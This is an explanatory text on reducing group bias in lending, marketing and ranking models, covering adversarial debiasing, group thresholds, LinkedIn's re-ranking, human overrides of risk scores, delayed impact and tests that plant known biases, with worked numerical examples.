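Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two models together. One predicts the outcome, and the other, the adversary, predicts a person's group from the first model's output. If the adversary can do no better with the output than without it, the output contains no information about the group.

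The kind of fairness depends on the data the adversary receives. For statistical parity, it receives only the predicted score. For equalized odds, it also receives the recorded outcome, so the score may differ between groups only as far as the outcomes do. For equal opportunity, it trains only on data from people with good outcomes.

At each step, the predictor's weights W move against the direction

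∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A,

where L_P is the predictor's loss, L_A is the adversary's loss, and ∇ marks the direction in which each rises fastest. The first term improves the prediction. The second, the projection of ∇L_P onto ∇L_A, removes the part of that improvement that would affect the adversary's loss. The last term makes the adversary's job harder, and α sets how strongly.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues invented data in which one group tends to have higher values of u, an input that helps to predict the outcome. A second input, r, is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else. Ordinary training gave a score based on 0.7u + 0.7r, so the model favoured the group both through u and directly through r. Training with an adversary gave a score based on 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The model had learned to subtract the group's advantage in u, which it could do only because it had access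 to r.

On US census data, the method brought the error rates for men and women to within 1% of each other, with little loss of accuracy in predicting income. But its guarantee holds only if both models settle into a stable solution and the adversary becomes as good as possible at its task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical assumptions don't hold for most neural networks and that getting the training to settle is difficult in practice.

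A weak adversary is particularly dangerous because it can make training appear to have removed information about the group when the adversary was just too simple to find it. To check for this after training, the lender can fit a new, more flexible model to guess the group from the scores, and should also measure the gap directly.

### Putting the worst-off group first

Instead of limiting the gap, the lender can minimise the loss of whichever group does worst:

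minimise over f the largest value, across groups g, of E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | g].

The shop described earlier had to choose between a formula that was wrong for 5% of A and 30% of B, and one that was wrong for 8% of A and 10% of B. The first had the lower average loss. The second is better under the new objective, because its higher error rate is 10% rather than 30%.

Training a model to do better on its worst-off group can fail in a large neural network. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, point out that such a network can fit its training data perfectly. The training loss is then close to zero for every group, so the method has no worst-off group to prioritise, even if the model does badly on new people from one of the groups. Stopping the training early, or penalising large weights more than usual, prevents the perfect fit. With these changes,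 accuracy for the worst-off group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

The objective also makes little sense when a group's errors come from missing information. Suppose nothing in the lender's data can bring B's error rate below 25%. Two models that reach 25% for B then count as equally good, even if one is wrong for 5% of A and the other for 24%, because B is the worst-off group under both. Wrong labels cause a similar problem, since even an accurate model is marked wrong where B's labels are wrong, which makes B look worse served than it is.

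### Letting the pattern differ between groups

None of these objectives gives the model a better description of group B. When an input means different things in different groups, the lender needs a model that can represent the difference. In a simple scoring formula, it can add an interaction, a term that multiplies the input by group membership:

score = b₀ + b₁ × input + b₂ × group + b₃ × input × group.

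With group = 0 for A and 1 for B, the input has an effect of b₁ in A and b₁ + b₃ in B. Fitting a separate model for each group goes further and lets every pattern differ.

Suppose the only input is whether an applicant has moved house in the past year. In A, moving tends to be a sign of trouble, but in B most people who move do so for a better job.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
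| Moved | 120 (40% repay) | 240 (62.5% repay) | 360 (55% repay) |
| Stayed | 480 (73% repay) | 160 (31% repay) | 640 (63% repay) |

With a threshold of 60%, a shared model approves everyone who stayed. This includes 88% of A's repayers but only 25% of B's, and 238 of the 640 loans default. A model with the interaction approves A's stayers and B's movers. It still approves 88% of A's repayers but raises B's share to 75%, and the lender makes more loans (720) with fewer defaults (218).

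A constraint on the shared model could not have done this. It could have made the model approve more people in B, but the model still could not have identified the movers as the safer ones.

Real differences between groups are rarely this sharp, and separate models did little to narrow the gap for American mortgage applicants. If a group has too few records for its own model, analysts can compromise by keeping one model and penalising large interaction terms, so that B's pattern differs from A's only where the records strongly support it. All of these models require group membership as an input when a decision is made, and the law restricts its use in lending.

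### Targeting offers without targeting groups

Marketing models often predict something other than an outcome. A shop deciding who should get a coupon wants to know whom the coupon would persuade, and not who would buy anyway. For a customer with characteristics x, it estimates the effect

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

where Y(1) is what the customer would do with the coupon and Y(0) is what they would do without it. It then sends coupons to the customers with the largest predicted effects. If those effects are related to age or race, so are the coupons.

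Deleting the protected attributes doesn't reliably remove bias. When Kamiran and Calders removed sex from their training data, the gap between men and women fell from 35 to 18 percentage points on a Dutch census but stayed at about 16.5 points on an American one. Ascarza and Israeli (2022) add that deletion can increase the bias, and can make it undetectable, in *Eliminating Unintended Bias in Personalized Policies Using Bias-Eliminating Adapted Trees (BEAT)*.

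Their method changes how decision trees divide up customers. An ordinary tree for this task looks for the question that best separates customers whom the offer would affect strongly from those it would affect weakly. The adapted tree subtracts a penalty when the question also separates people by a protected attribute. In simplified form, each possible split gets the score

difference in effect − γ × difference in protected attributes,

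where the firm chooses γ.

For example, suppose dividing customers by how often they order food gives a 10-point difference in the coupon's effect, but one group is 70% women and the other 30%. Dividing them by how often they use coupons gives a 7-point difference, with equal shares of women. If γ is 0.1, the scores are 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 6 and 7 − 0.1 × 0 = 7, so the tree splits on coupon use. If γ were zero, it would split on how often customers order food.

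Ascarza and Israeli validated the method with simulations and an online experiment with 3,146 participants. In the experiment, as Haanappel (2022) describes it in *Achieving fair personalization policies in marketing*, each participant chose between a gift card for Panera Bread and one for Domino's Pizza. Both cards were worth $5 for one group, while the other group was offered a $10 Domino's card to imitate a $5 coupon. The data included 190 unprotected variables, such as favourite brands and exercise habits, and 14 variables on age, race and gender.

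The adapted trees produced a more balanced allocation, but Haanappel notes in a bachelor's thesis that their targeting was not statistically significantly better than targeting after simply removing the protected variables. The reason to use the trees is therefore to balance the offers rather than to sell more pizza. A balanced allocation isn't always the right goal, however. A health insurer offering free check-ups might want to reach older people more often because they benefit more.

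*Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average predicted effect for a group can be systematically wrong, so comparing the averages for women and for men can mislead a firm that is checking its results. If the firm has run an experiment, it can check each group's average against the actual difference in outcomes between people in that group who received the offer and those who didn't.

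### Choosing among equally accurate models

Many models can be almost equally accurate on the same data, which researchers call model multiplicity. These models make different mistakes, so they can treat groups very differently. If a firm stops at the first model that performs well, it leaves the size of the gap between groups partly to chance.

The lender's original decisions show how this can happen. It refused 140 people who would have repaid and approved 60 who would default, so it was right about 80% of its 1,000 applicants. Another model might make the same decisions in A but approve 160 repayers and 40 defaulters in B. It would refuse 20 fewer repayers and approve 20 more defaulters, so its accuracy would also be 80%. Yet the ratio of approval rates would rise from 0.67 to 0.83, and the ten-point gap in true positive rates would disappear.

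These two models are equally accurate but may not be equally profitable. If a default costs six times as much as a good loan earns, the second model gains 20 units and loses 120. The lender should compare models on the measure it cares about, using its actual costs.

A firm can search for a less biased model of similar accuracy by training many models with different algorithms, settings, inputs and random numbers. It then keeps every model within, say, half a percentage point of the best accuracy and picks the one with the smallest gap between groups. In US law, a model found this way may count as a less discriminatory alternative.

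d'Alosio and Moussa (2026), in *FairRF*, automate a search of this kind for random forests. Each candidate has its own number of trees, maximum depth and other settings, and its own share of training records in which the group label is flipped. That makes 13,230 possible combinations. The program starts with random ones, keeps those with the best accuracy and the smallest gap in favourable decisions, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. It returns a set of models in which none is better than another on both measures, so that a manager can choose between them.

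In a comparison with 26 other approaches across 11 scenarios, the search significantly improved fairness over ordinary models, with predictions about as good, and did so more consistently than existing methods across different definitions of fairness. However, flipping group labels goes beyond choosing among ordinary models. Flipping half of them at random makes the group column useless to the model, and flipping all of them makes the model apply to each group what it learned about the other.

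The data limit how much a search for a fairer model can achieve. When all the models rely on the same thin credit files or the same biased outcome, the best of them may be only slightly fairer than the rest.

### Improvements that disappear

The more models a firm tries, the more likely it is that one will look fair by chance. Suppose the lender holds back 250 applicants for testing, including 100 repayers in A and 50 in B. If the true gap in true positive rates is ten points, the standard error of the measured gap is 7.6 points, so a model with a measured gap of two points may not have reduced the true gap at all.

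Random seeds add to this uncertainty. A seed is a number that sets a model's starting values, the order of its training records and often how the data is split into training and test sets. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* found that models trained on different samples of the same data can disagree so much about some people that the decisions for them are effectively arbitrary. The lender should therefore train each candidate with several seeds and look at the whole range of gaps. It should also hold back one set of applicants and use it only to measure the model it finally picks.

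Flexible models can also meet a fairness constraint on the records they have memorised but break it on new data. *FIFA* (2022) addresses this problem for training data in which some groups or outcomes are rare. It combines the reductions method with a training procedure designed for such data, and fairness carried over to new data significantly better than with the reductions method alone.

A model that passes every test can still become unfair when the applicants change. In the income example, the lender met the four-fifths rule by approving 59% of people with low incomes. If the share of B with high incomes then falls from 25% to 15%, the same model approves 65% of B and still 86% of A, and the ratio of B's approval rate to A's drops to 0.75. To get back to 0.8, the lender would have to approve about 66% of people with low incomes.

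## Adjusting the outputs, and what staff do with them

Post-processing lets the lender change its decisions without retraining the model. The lender can adjust the scores, the thresholds or the order in which it ranks people. To work out the adjustment, it needs past scores, outcomes and group membership, but not the model's inputs, so it can adjust even a credit score bought from a vendor.

### Separate thresholds

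In the original example, the lender could meet equalized odds by lowering group B's threshold enough to approve 40 more of its members, of whom 20 would repay and 20 would default.

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 360 | 160 | 200 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Precision | 88.9% | 87.5% | 80% |

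The ratio of approval rates rises from 0.67 to 0.83, above the four-fifths mark. But one in five of B's approved borrowers now defaults, compared with one in nine of A's. If a default loses four times what a repaid loan earns, the extra loans earn 20 units and lose 80, so the lender's profit falls from 220 units to 160.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) explains how to find such thresholds. As the lender lowers a group's threshold, it approves more repayers but also more defaulters. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives a curve for each group. For equal opportunity, the lender picks a true positive rate and finds the threshold on each curve that produces it. It can try every rate and keep the most profitable one.

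Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because both rates have to match. One threshold per group is enough only where the curves cross, as they do in the example. If they don't cross at a useful point, the lender has to make some decisions at random.

For example, suppose the scores were less accurate for B, so that approving 80% of its repayers meant approving 30% of its defaulters. The lender would then have to approve 30% of A's defaulters too, while still approving only 80% of A's repayers. No single threshold for A can do that, but a mixture of two can.

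| Threshold for group A | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 10% |
| Lenient | 100% | 70% |
| Lenient for a random third of applicants, strict for the rest | 80% | 30% |

Everyone above the strict threshold gets a loan, and everyone between the two thresholds has a one-in-three chance. According to *Attainability and Optimality* (2022), post-processing can always achieve equalized odds for yes-or-no decisions. But the result here is hard to defend. Compared with A's original threshold, the lender makes 20 more loans to people in A who will default and no more to those who will repay, and the change helps nobody in B.

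Hardt and colleagues estimated what each rule would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Their hypothetical lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid falling 90 days behind on any account. It makes the most profit by setting each group's threshold at the score where 82% of that group avoid falling that far behind.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for all races | 99.3% |
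| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds costs much more than equal opportunity because the lender can't use the scores' greater accuracy for white applicants. The lender has to treat every group's scores as if they were as inaccurate as those of the group hardest to predict. It also lends more cautiously, so people of every race who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan.

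Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in making the lender pay for inaccurate scores. A lender that only maximises profit may not bother learning to assess a small group. Under equal opportunity, its mistakes about that group cost it money, so it has a reason to collect better data. They recommend post-processing only when better inputs and more data are no longer an option.

They also show that the method can't identify why a gap exists. They describe two imaginary populations. In one, the score uses a feature such as the language a person speaks at home, which helps to predict repayment only because it indicates the person's group. In the other, the score uses wealth, which directly affects repayment and differs between groups. With suitable numbers, the scores, groups and outcomes follow the same pattern in both populations, so the lender would make the same adjustment. That adjustment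 removes a stereotype if the score relies on language, but compensates people for being poorer if it relies on wealth. A lender may want to do only one of these, so it needs to know what the score relies on.

### Borderline cases and adjusted scores

Reject-option classification changes decisions only for people near the threshold, where the model is least certain. *Themis-ml* (2017), a paper about a software library, describes the method. The firm picks a number θ between 0.5 and 1. If θ is 0.6, everyone in B with a predicted repayment probability between 40% and 60% gets a loan, and everyone in A in that range is refused one. Outside the range, the usual threshold of 50% applies.

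This is equivalent to thresholds of 40% for B and 60% for A. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) expresses the rule by weighting the mistakes. Refusing a repayer in B, or approving a defaulter in A, counts as θ/(1 − θ) times as bad as the opposite mistake, which is 1.5 times here.

The method is based on the idea that bias most easily affects borderline decisions. But it denies loans to some people in A who would otherwise get them, which would not happen if the lender only lowered B's threshold. Centring the range on a 50% chance of repayment is also wrong for most lenders. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even, so it would have to move the whole range up.

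A firm can also pass borderline decisions to a person instead of reversing them. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) develops a way to do this on top of any trained model. The firm sets the share of each group's cases that the model may leave undecided, and the method finds the most accurate decisions that avoid a disparity between groups. Without these limits, a model whose predictions were less certain for B could leave far more of B's applicants waiting for a manual review.

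A lender can also adjust the scores themselves. Adding 40 points to every score in B and keeping a threshold of 620 approves the same people as lowering B's threshold to 580. But anyone who later reads the scores may be misled, because a score of 620 would now mean a higher risk in B. Calibrated equalized odds, a method by Pleiss and colleagues, avoids this by keeping the meaning of a score the same in both groups. However, it can't fully equalise both error rates when base rates differ.

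### Reordering search results

A recruiter who searches LinkedIn for accountants gets a ranked list, so adjusting the output means changing people's positions in it. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe how LinkedIn, their employer, did this for gender.

For each search, the system finds the shares of men and women among all candidates who match the recruiter's criteria. It then tries to keep close to those shares at every point in the list. If a gender's share is p, the top k results should include at least p × k people of that gender, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up. The system fills one position at a time. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, it takes that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate whose gender is still below its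 maximum.

Suppose 60% of the matching candidates are men, and the model scores every man above every woman. The original list would list all the men first. The adjusted list has women in positions 3, 5, 8 and 10, so they make up four of the top ten. Within each gender, the order stays the same.

LinkedIn tested this for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom it randomly assigned to the adjusted rankings.

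| | Original ranking | Adjusted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the minimum for both genders throughout the list | 33% | 95% |
| Less well represented gender's share of the top 100, compared with its target | about 77% | about 99% |

Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed significantly. LinkedIn then introduced the adjusted rankings for all users of the product.

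This is strong evidence that a firm can re-rank people on a large scale without losing business. But the test measured who appeared in the results, and an unchanged number of messages doesn't show whether more women received one or were hired. The target also depends on who matches the search. If women are less likely to list a skill they have, too few of them will match, and the system will reproduce that shortage in its results.

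Geyik and colleagues proved that the method always meets the minimums for up to three groups, but with four or more, two groups can need the same position to meet theirs. An employer that wanted to balance combinations of gender and age would need another of their algorithms, which plans several positions ahead and always meets the minimums.

LinkedIn chose post-processing mostly for practical reasons. The same component works with any model, so engineers can replace the model without redesigning the correction. LinkedIn also applies other rules after the model has scored people, such as removing candidates who already work at the recruiter's company, and these rules could undo an earlier correction. Results from a large benchmark also favour post-processing, but the method depends on the information the firm gives it.

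### When the adjustment uses the wrong information

The lender can apply separate thresholds only if it knows each applicant's group when it decides. Hardt and colleagues assume that it does. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) examines the method without that assumption. Suppose the lender guesses group membership from names and addresses, and mistakes a random 20% of B for members of A. These people still face the old threshold, so the lender approves 78% of B's repayers instead of 80%. It also applies the lower threshold to anyone in A whom it mistakes for a member of B. In the United States, setting thresholds by group may count as disparate treatment.

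Wrongly recorded outcomes are a more serious problem, because the lender sets the thresholds by counting recorded repayers. Even a lender that knew one branch's records were too strict couldn't fix this well with a threshold. If the model gives that branch's customers very low scores, the lender would have to approve nearly everyone else in B, including many people who really would default, before it reached them.

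The records can also mislead even when every outcome in them is correct. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) studies what happens when past decisions determined whose outcomes the firm knows.

For example, suppose half of the repayers in each group have high scores and half have medium scores. In the past, loan officers approved all 400 of A's repayers, but in B they approved all 100 repayers with high scores and only 25 of the 100 with medium scores. The lender now wants to approve 80% of the repayers in each group. Its records contain only 125 repayers from B, so approving just the 100 with high scores seems to reach 80%. In A, it has to approve the 200 repayers with high scores and 120 with medium scores.

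| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved under the new thresholds | 320 | 100 |
| Repayers in the records | 400 | 125 |
| Apparent true positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| All repayers who applied | 400 | 200 |
| Actual true positive rate | 80% | 50% |

The adjusted thresholds still reflect the loan officers' harshness towards B. Kallus and Zhou proved that this will happen if past decisions left A's recorded repayers with the same or lower scores than A's repayers as a whole, and B's recorded repayers with higher scores than B's repayers as a whole. It can also happen if lenders screened both groups for good credit but screened B more strictly. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, every adjustment that gave both groups an apparent true positive rate between 58% and 95% still disadvantaged the same group.

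They then applied the idea to New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched people in the street. They trained a model to predict who was not carrying a weapon and set its thresholds so that, in the police data, it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They estimated that if police used the model on the whole city's population, the rate would stay at 11% for white people but rise to 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people. These estimates assume that the people police stopped resembled everyone else of the same race in the same precinct.

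A lender that has kept its rejected applications can correct for this kind of gap. In the example, officers approved one in four of B's repayers with medium scores, so each one in the records should count four times. B's estimated true positive rate then becomes 100/(100 + 25 × 4), or 50%, which is correct. The correction works only if past decisions depended on information that the lender recorded, and if every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. If officers had refused everyone in B with a medium score, the records would contain no such repayers, and the lender would have to make some experimental loans.

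### When staff follow or override the model

Even well-chosen thresholds don't settle who gets a loan if staff can overrule the model. After the lender lowers B's threshold, suppose loan officers overturn 20% of the refusals in A and 5% of those in B, as in the earlier example. Approvals rise from 360 to 408 in A and from 200 to 210 in B. The ratio of approval rates falls from 0.83 to 0.77, so the lender's final decisions fail the four-fifths rule even though the model's outputs pass it.

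Some of the best evidence on how people respond to such systems comes from the courts. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies bail decisions in Kentucky, where a points system classified each defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but the way risk was calculated stayed the same.

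*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that judges did this in only 32% of low- and moderate-risk cases in the months before the law. Afterwards the rate rose by about half. The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some may previously have ignored. After allowing for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

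Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point to the law. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges would have learned little about these people from a risk level, so the increase probably didn't come from better information.

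McKay compares this with lending, where only mistaken approvals are discovered. Loan officers therefore have a reason to be too strict, and a recommendation to approve could make them less strict.

But judges still overrode many recommendations. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%. These figures measure release from jail, not bail conditions. Dropping the money bail requirement didn't always change whether defendants were released, because some would have paid and gone home anyway.

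Judges also departed from the recommendations more often for some groups of defendants than for others. In work that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk, which increased racial disparities. Skeem and colleagues found a similar problem with defendants' socioeconomic status.

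Group thresholds might provoke this behaviour in a bank. The 40 people whom the lender newly approves in B have lower scores than some people it refuses in A. A loan officer who sees the scores may mistake these approvals for errors and reverse them. An officer who sees only a recommendation to approve has less reason to reverse it.

If the lender prohibited overrides, it might lose useful information. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which store managers improved on an automatic ordering system because they had information that the system lacked. In studies of pricing, human judgement helped with some products and with unusual or complex clients, but not in general. These studies measured business results, not fairness. Still, a loan officer who knew that one branch kept overly strict records could correct decisions that no threshold would fix. Rather than ban overrides, the lender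 would do better to require a written reason for each one and compare override rates for people in A and B who have the same score.

### What happens to borrowers later

A loan also improves or damages the borrower's credit record. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines whether fairness rules help disadvantaged groups once these effects are included.

In their model, a person with score x repays with probability ρ(x). If repaying raises the score by c₊ points and defaulting lowers it by c₋, the expected change for a borrower is

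Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) − c₋(1 − ρ(x)).

People who don't get a loan keep the same score, so the average change for the group is the sum of these changes over everyone who gets a loan, divided by the size of the whole group.

Suppose repaying adds 50 points and defaulting removes 150. The lender could use any of three thresholds for the 400 people in B.

| Threshold for group B | Repay | Default | Average change in B's scores |
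|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 140 | 20 | +10 points |
| Equal error rates | 160 | 40 | +5 points |
| Equal approval rates | 170 | 70 | −5 points |

Equalising error rates halves the group's gain, and equalising approval rates turns it into a loss. Liu and colleagues proved that requiring equal approval rates or equal true positive rates can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. A lender that only maximises profit never lowers the average if every loan it expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. That condition holds here because the lender expects a profit only when the chance of repayment is above 80%, and the borrower's expected score rises whenever it is above 75%.

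The result depends on whether B's scores are accurate. Suppose the model has underestimated the 40 people whom the lender approves to equalise error rates, and 36 of them repay. B's average gain then rises from 10 points to 13, and the lender earns 20 units instead of losing 60. Liu and colleagues also found that fairness rules do harm in fewer situations when a bank underestimates the disadvantaged group. So before lowering a threshold, a lender should find out whether its scores for B are too low or B's applicants really are less able to repay.

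The model covers only one round of lending and treats a refusal as harmless, although someone who can't borrow may lose the chance to study or start a business. A credit score is also a narrow measure of how well someone is doing. As an alternative to fairness constraints, Liu and colleagues suggest that a firm with good data on later outcomes could choose the decisions that help a group most while keeping profit above a set level. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, developed a training algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a model with unfair long-term effects below a limit the user chooses.

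### What to monitor

Few firms can predict these effects, so they have to keep measuring them. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the pool of loan applicants may change with the economy or with who decides to apply. A threshold that equalised error rates last year may not do so now. De-Arteaga and colleagues recommend routinely checking the model and the staff together after launch.

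| What the lender should compare between groups | What a change might mean |
|---|---|
| Number of applicants and their scores | Different people are applying, or some have given up |
| The model's recommendations and the final decisions | Staff override the model more often for one group |
| Repayment among borrowers with the same score | The score no longer means the same thing in both groups |
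| Repayment in a small random sample of people below the threshold | The model is refusing people who would repay |
| Borrowers' credit scores a year or two later | The loans are harming some of the people who receive them |

A lender that reacts to every monthly figure will often react to chance variation. If 75 people from A and 50 from B apply each month, and the true approval rates are 60% and 50%, the measured ratio of B's rate to A's will fall below 0.8 in about four months out of ten. Combining several months gives a more reliable figure but delays the discovery of a real problem.

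Defaults take even longer to appear. Early missed payments can provide a warning, as long as the lender checks that they predict default equally well in both groups.

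## Tests that plant a known bias and try the corrections

A lender that waits for defaults learns slowly whether a bias correction worked. Researchers can find out sooner by taking data they treat as correct and adding a bias of their choosing to the training records. They then train a model on the biased records, apply a correction, and score the result against the original data.

For example, a researcher could take 10,000 loan records, relabel a fifth of group B's repayers as defaulters in the training set, leave the test set alone and try each correction. The researcher could then repeat the test with a different bias, perhaps by deleting a fifth of B's repayers instead of relabeling them. If a different correction works best the second time, the right correction depends on the source of the bias, as De-Arteaga and colleagues argued from their review of the literature.

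### A theorem about recovering the best rule

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked through this kind of test mathematically. Their model has a group A and a disadvantaged group B, which makes up a share r of the population. Each group has a best possible decision rule, and the two rules may use the inputs differently. Both rules accept the same share of their group and err at random on the same share of people, η, so the two groups have equal base rates.

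The records for A are correct, but those for B can have two kinds of bias. Under sampling bias, each repayer in B stays in the records with probability β and otherwise disappears. Under label bias, each repayer in B appears as a defaulter with probability ν.

Suppose there are 2,400 applicants, a quarter of them in group B (r = 1/4). The best rules accept half of each group and are wrong for a third of people (η = 1/3). Only a third of the people in B who repay stay in the records (β = 1/3).

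| Group B | Would repay | Would default | Repayers left in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule accepts | 200 | 100 | 67 |
| Best rule refuses | 100 | 200 | 33 |

Among the 300 people the best rule accepts, the records now contain 67 repayers and 100 defaulters. Refusing them all leads to fewer recorded errors than accepting them, so ordinary training produces a model that refuses everyone in B.

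An equal opportunity constraint prevents this. B's repayers disappeared at the same rate among applicants the best rule accepts and those it refuses, so the rule still accepts two-thirds of B's recorded repayers, the same share as in A, and meets the constraint. A model that refuses everyone in B can meet the constraint only by also refusing everyone in A. That would remove 33 recorded errors in B but add 300 in A, so training produces the best rule.

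In general, equal opportunity recovers the best rule from this kind of sampling bias if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0.

The first term measures how far repayers outnumber defaulters among the people in A whom the best rule accepts. The second does the same for B, using the damaged records. Here the sum is 0.75 × 0.333 + 0.25 × (0.222 − 0.333), or about 0.22. Refusing everybody would cause 267 extra errors, and dividing that by the 1,200 people whom the best rules accept gives the same figure.

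If the sum were negative, the constraint would make the model refuse everyone in both groups. With r = 1/4, that would happen if the best rule were wrong for 45% of people and only one in ten of B's repayers stayed in the records.

The next table shows which corrections can recover the best rule. The results are Blum and Stangl's, except the entry for statistical parity under label bias. Each "yes" for a constraint depends on a condition like the one above.

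| Correction | Repayers in B are missing | Repayers in B appear as defaulters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity constraint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds constraint | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Statistical parity constraint | No | Yes | No |

Equal opportunity does best. It works for any amount of either bias, or of both together, if group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong for fewer than a third of people.

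Equalized odds fails under label bias because it also compares false positive rates. Suppose half of B's repayers are recorded as defaulters (ν = 1/2). The best rule accepts 300 people in B, and 200 of them are among the group's 450 recorded defaulters. The rule's recorded false positive rate is then 44% in B and 33% in A, so equalized odds forbids it. Equal opportunity compares only the acceptance rates of recorded repayers, and the rule still accepts two-thirds of those in B.

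Reweighting works in the same example. B's recorded repayment rate is 25% and A's is 50%, so the lender counts each recorded repayer in B three times to make the rates equal. Repayers then outweigh defaulters by 300 to 200 among the people the best rule accepts, and defaulters outweigh repayers by 250 to 150 among those it refuses. Reweighting always assumes that the groups truly repay at the same rate.

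When both biases are present, each can hide the other by offsetting its effect on the repayment rate. Suppose 100 of 400 people in B would repay, and the inputs identify them perfectly. Two-thirds of the defaulters are missing from the records, and half the repayers are recorded as defaulters. The records then contain 50 repayers and 150 defaulters, so the repayment rate is still 25% and reweighting changes nothing. But the wrong labels remain, and with slightly more label bias the model would refuse all 100 repayers.

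Statistical parity fails when repayers are missing from the data. In the original example, the best rule accepts 42% of B's remaining records and 50% of A's, so it violates the constraint. Blum and Stangl write that statistical parity has similar limitations under label bias, but this doesn't follow from their model. Label bias changes recorded outcomes without removing anyone, so the best rule still accepts half of each group. It therefore satisfies statistical parity, and it is selected under the same condition as with equal opportunity.

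### When the errors are not random

The theorem seems to contradict De-Arteaga and colleagues, who warn that fairness constraints may fail and mislead when the recorded outcomes are biased. But the theorem relies on two assumptions that a real lender often can't make.

One assumption is that label errors are unrelated to the other inputs. Suppose 150 of B's 300 repayers appear as defaulters, as before, but now all 150 are people the best rule accepts. That could happen if one strict branch served most of B's safest customers.

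| Group B | Recorded as repaying | Recorded as defaulting |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule accepts | 50 | 250 |
| Best rule refuses | 100 | 200 |

The best rule now accepts only a third of B's recorded repayers, so it violates the equal opportunity constraint. If the model can distinguish only these two kinds of applicant, the permitted rule with the fewest recorded errors accepts the 300 people in B whom it should refuse and refuses the 300 whom it should accept. The recorded true positive rate is 67% in both groups, but the real rate in B is 33%.

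The other assumption is that base rates are equal. If the best rules accept a share p of a group, their true positive rate in that group is

p(1 − η) / [p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η].

Suppose η is a third, and the best rules accept 80% of A and 50% of B. Then 60% of A and 50% of B repay, and the rules accept 89% of A's repayers but only 67% of B's. The best rules therefore violate equal opportunity even if every record is correct.

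So the advice to start with problem formulation or better outcome data still applies to most label bias. A constraint is a reasonable alternative if the lender has good evidence that its errors are random within group B and that the groups repay at similar rates. It could look for that evidence by rechecking a random sample of recorded defaults.

### How many records recovery takes

Blum and Stangl also assume unlimited data. To find out how much data a lender would need, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues built software that plants biases in data and tries corrections (*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, 2022). They invented applicants with three inputs, put 20% of them in group B, and set up the data so that even the best possible rule would be wrong for 40% of people. They then deleted varying shares of group B's positive cases (for a lender, the people who repay)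 and trained a simple model under an equalized odds constraint, repeating each test 50 times.

| Training records | Decisions that matched the best rule, averaged over all levels of bias |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

The theorem predicts 100% in each row. With 300 records, about 60 come from B and about 30 of those are positive, so deleting 90% of them leaves around three. The constrained model then matched the best rule for only 64% of people in B. Even with 3,000 records, the unconstrained model did better when 20% or less of B's positive cases were missing. The model had seven parameters, and a more complex one would probably need more data.

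A lender with a small dataset and mild sampling bias might therefore do better without the constraint. The constraint helps most when the bias is severe and the dataset is large.

Akpinar and colleagues also broke the theorem's assumptions one at a time, with 30,000 training records. When the best rules accepted 80% of A and 50% of B, the constrained model matched the best rule for only 42% of people in B, which is worse than random guessing. Randomly deleting 99% of B's records reduced the match in B to 69%, but the match stayed above 90% when smaller shares were deleted. Blanking out one of the three inputs had little effect until it was missing for everyone in B, which reduced the match to 64%.

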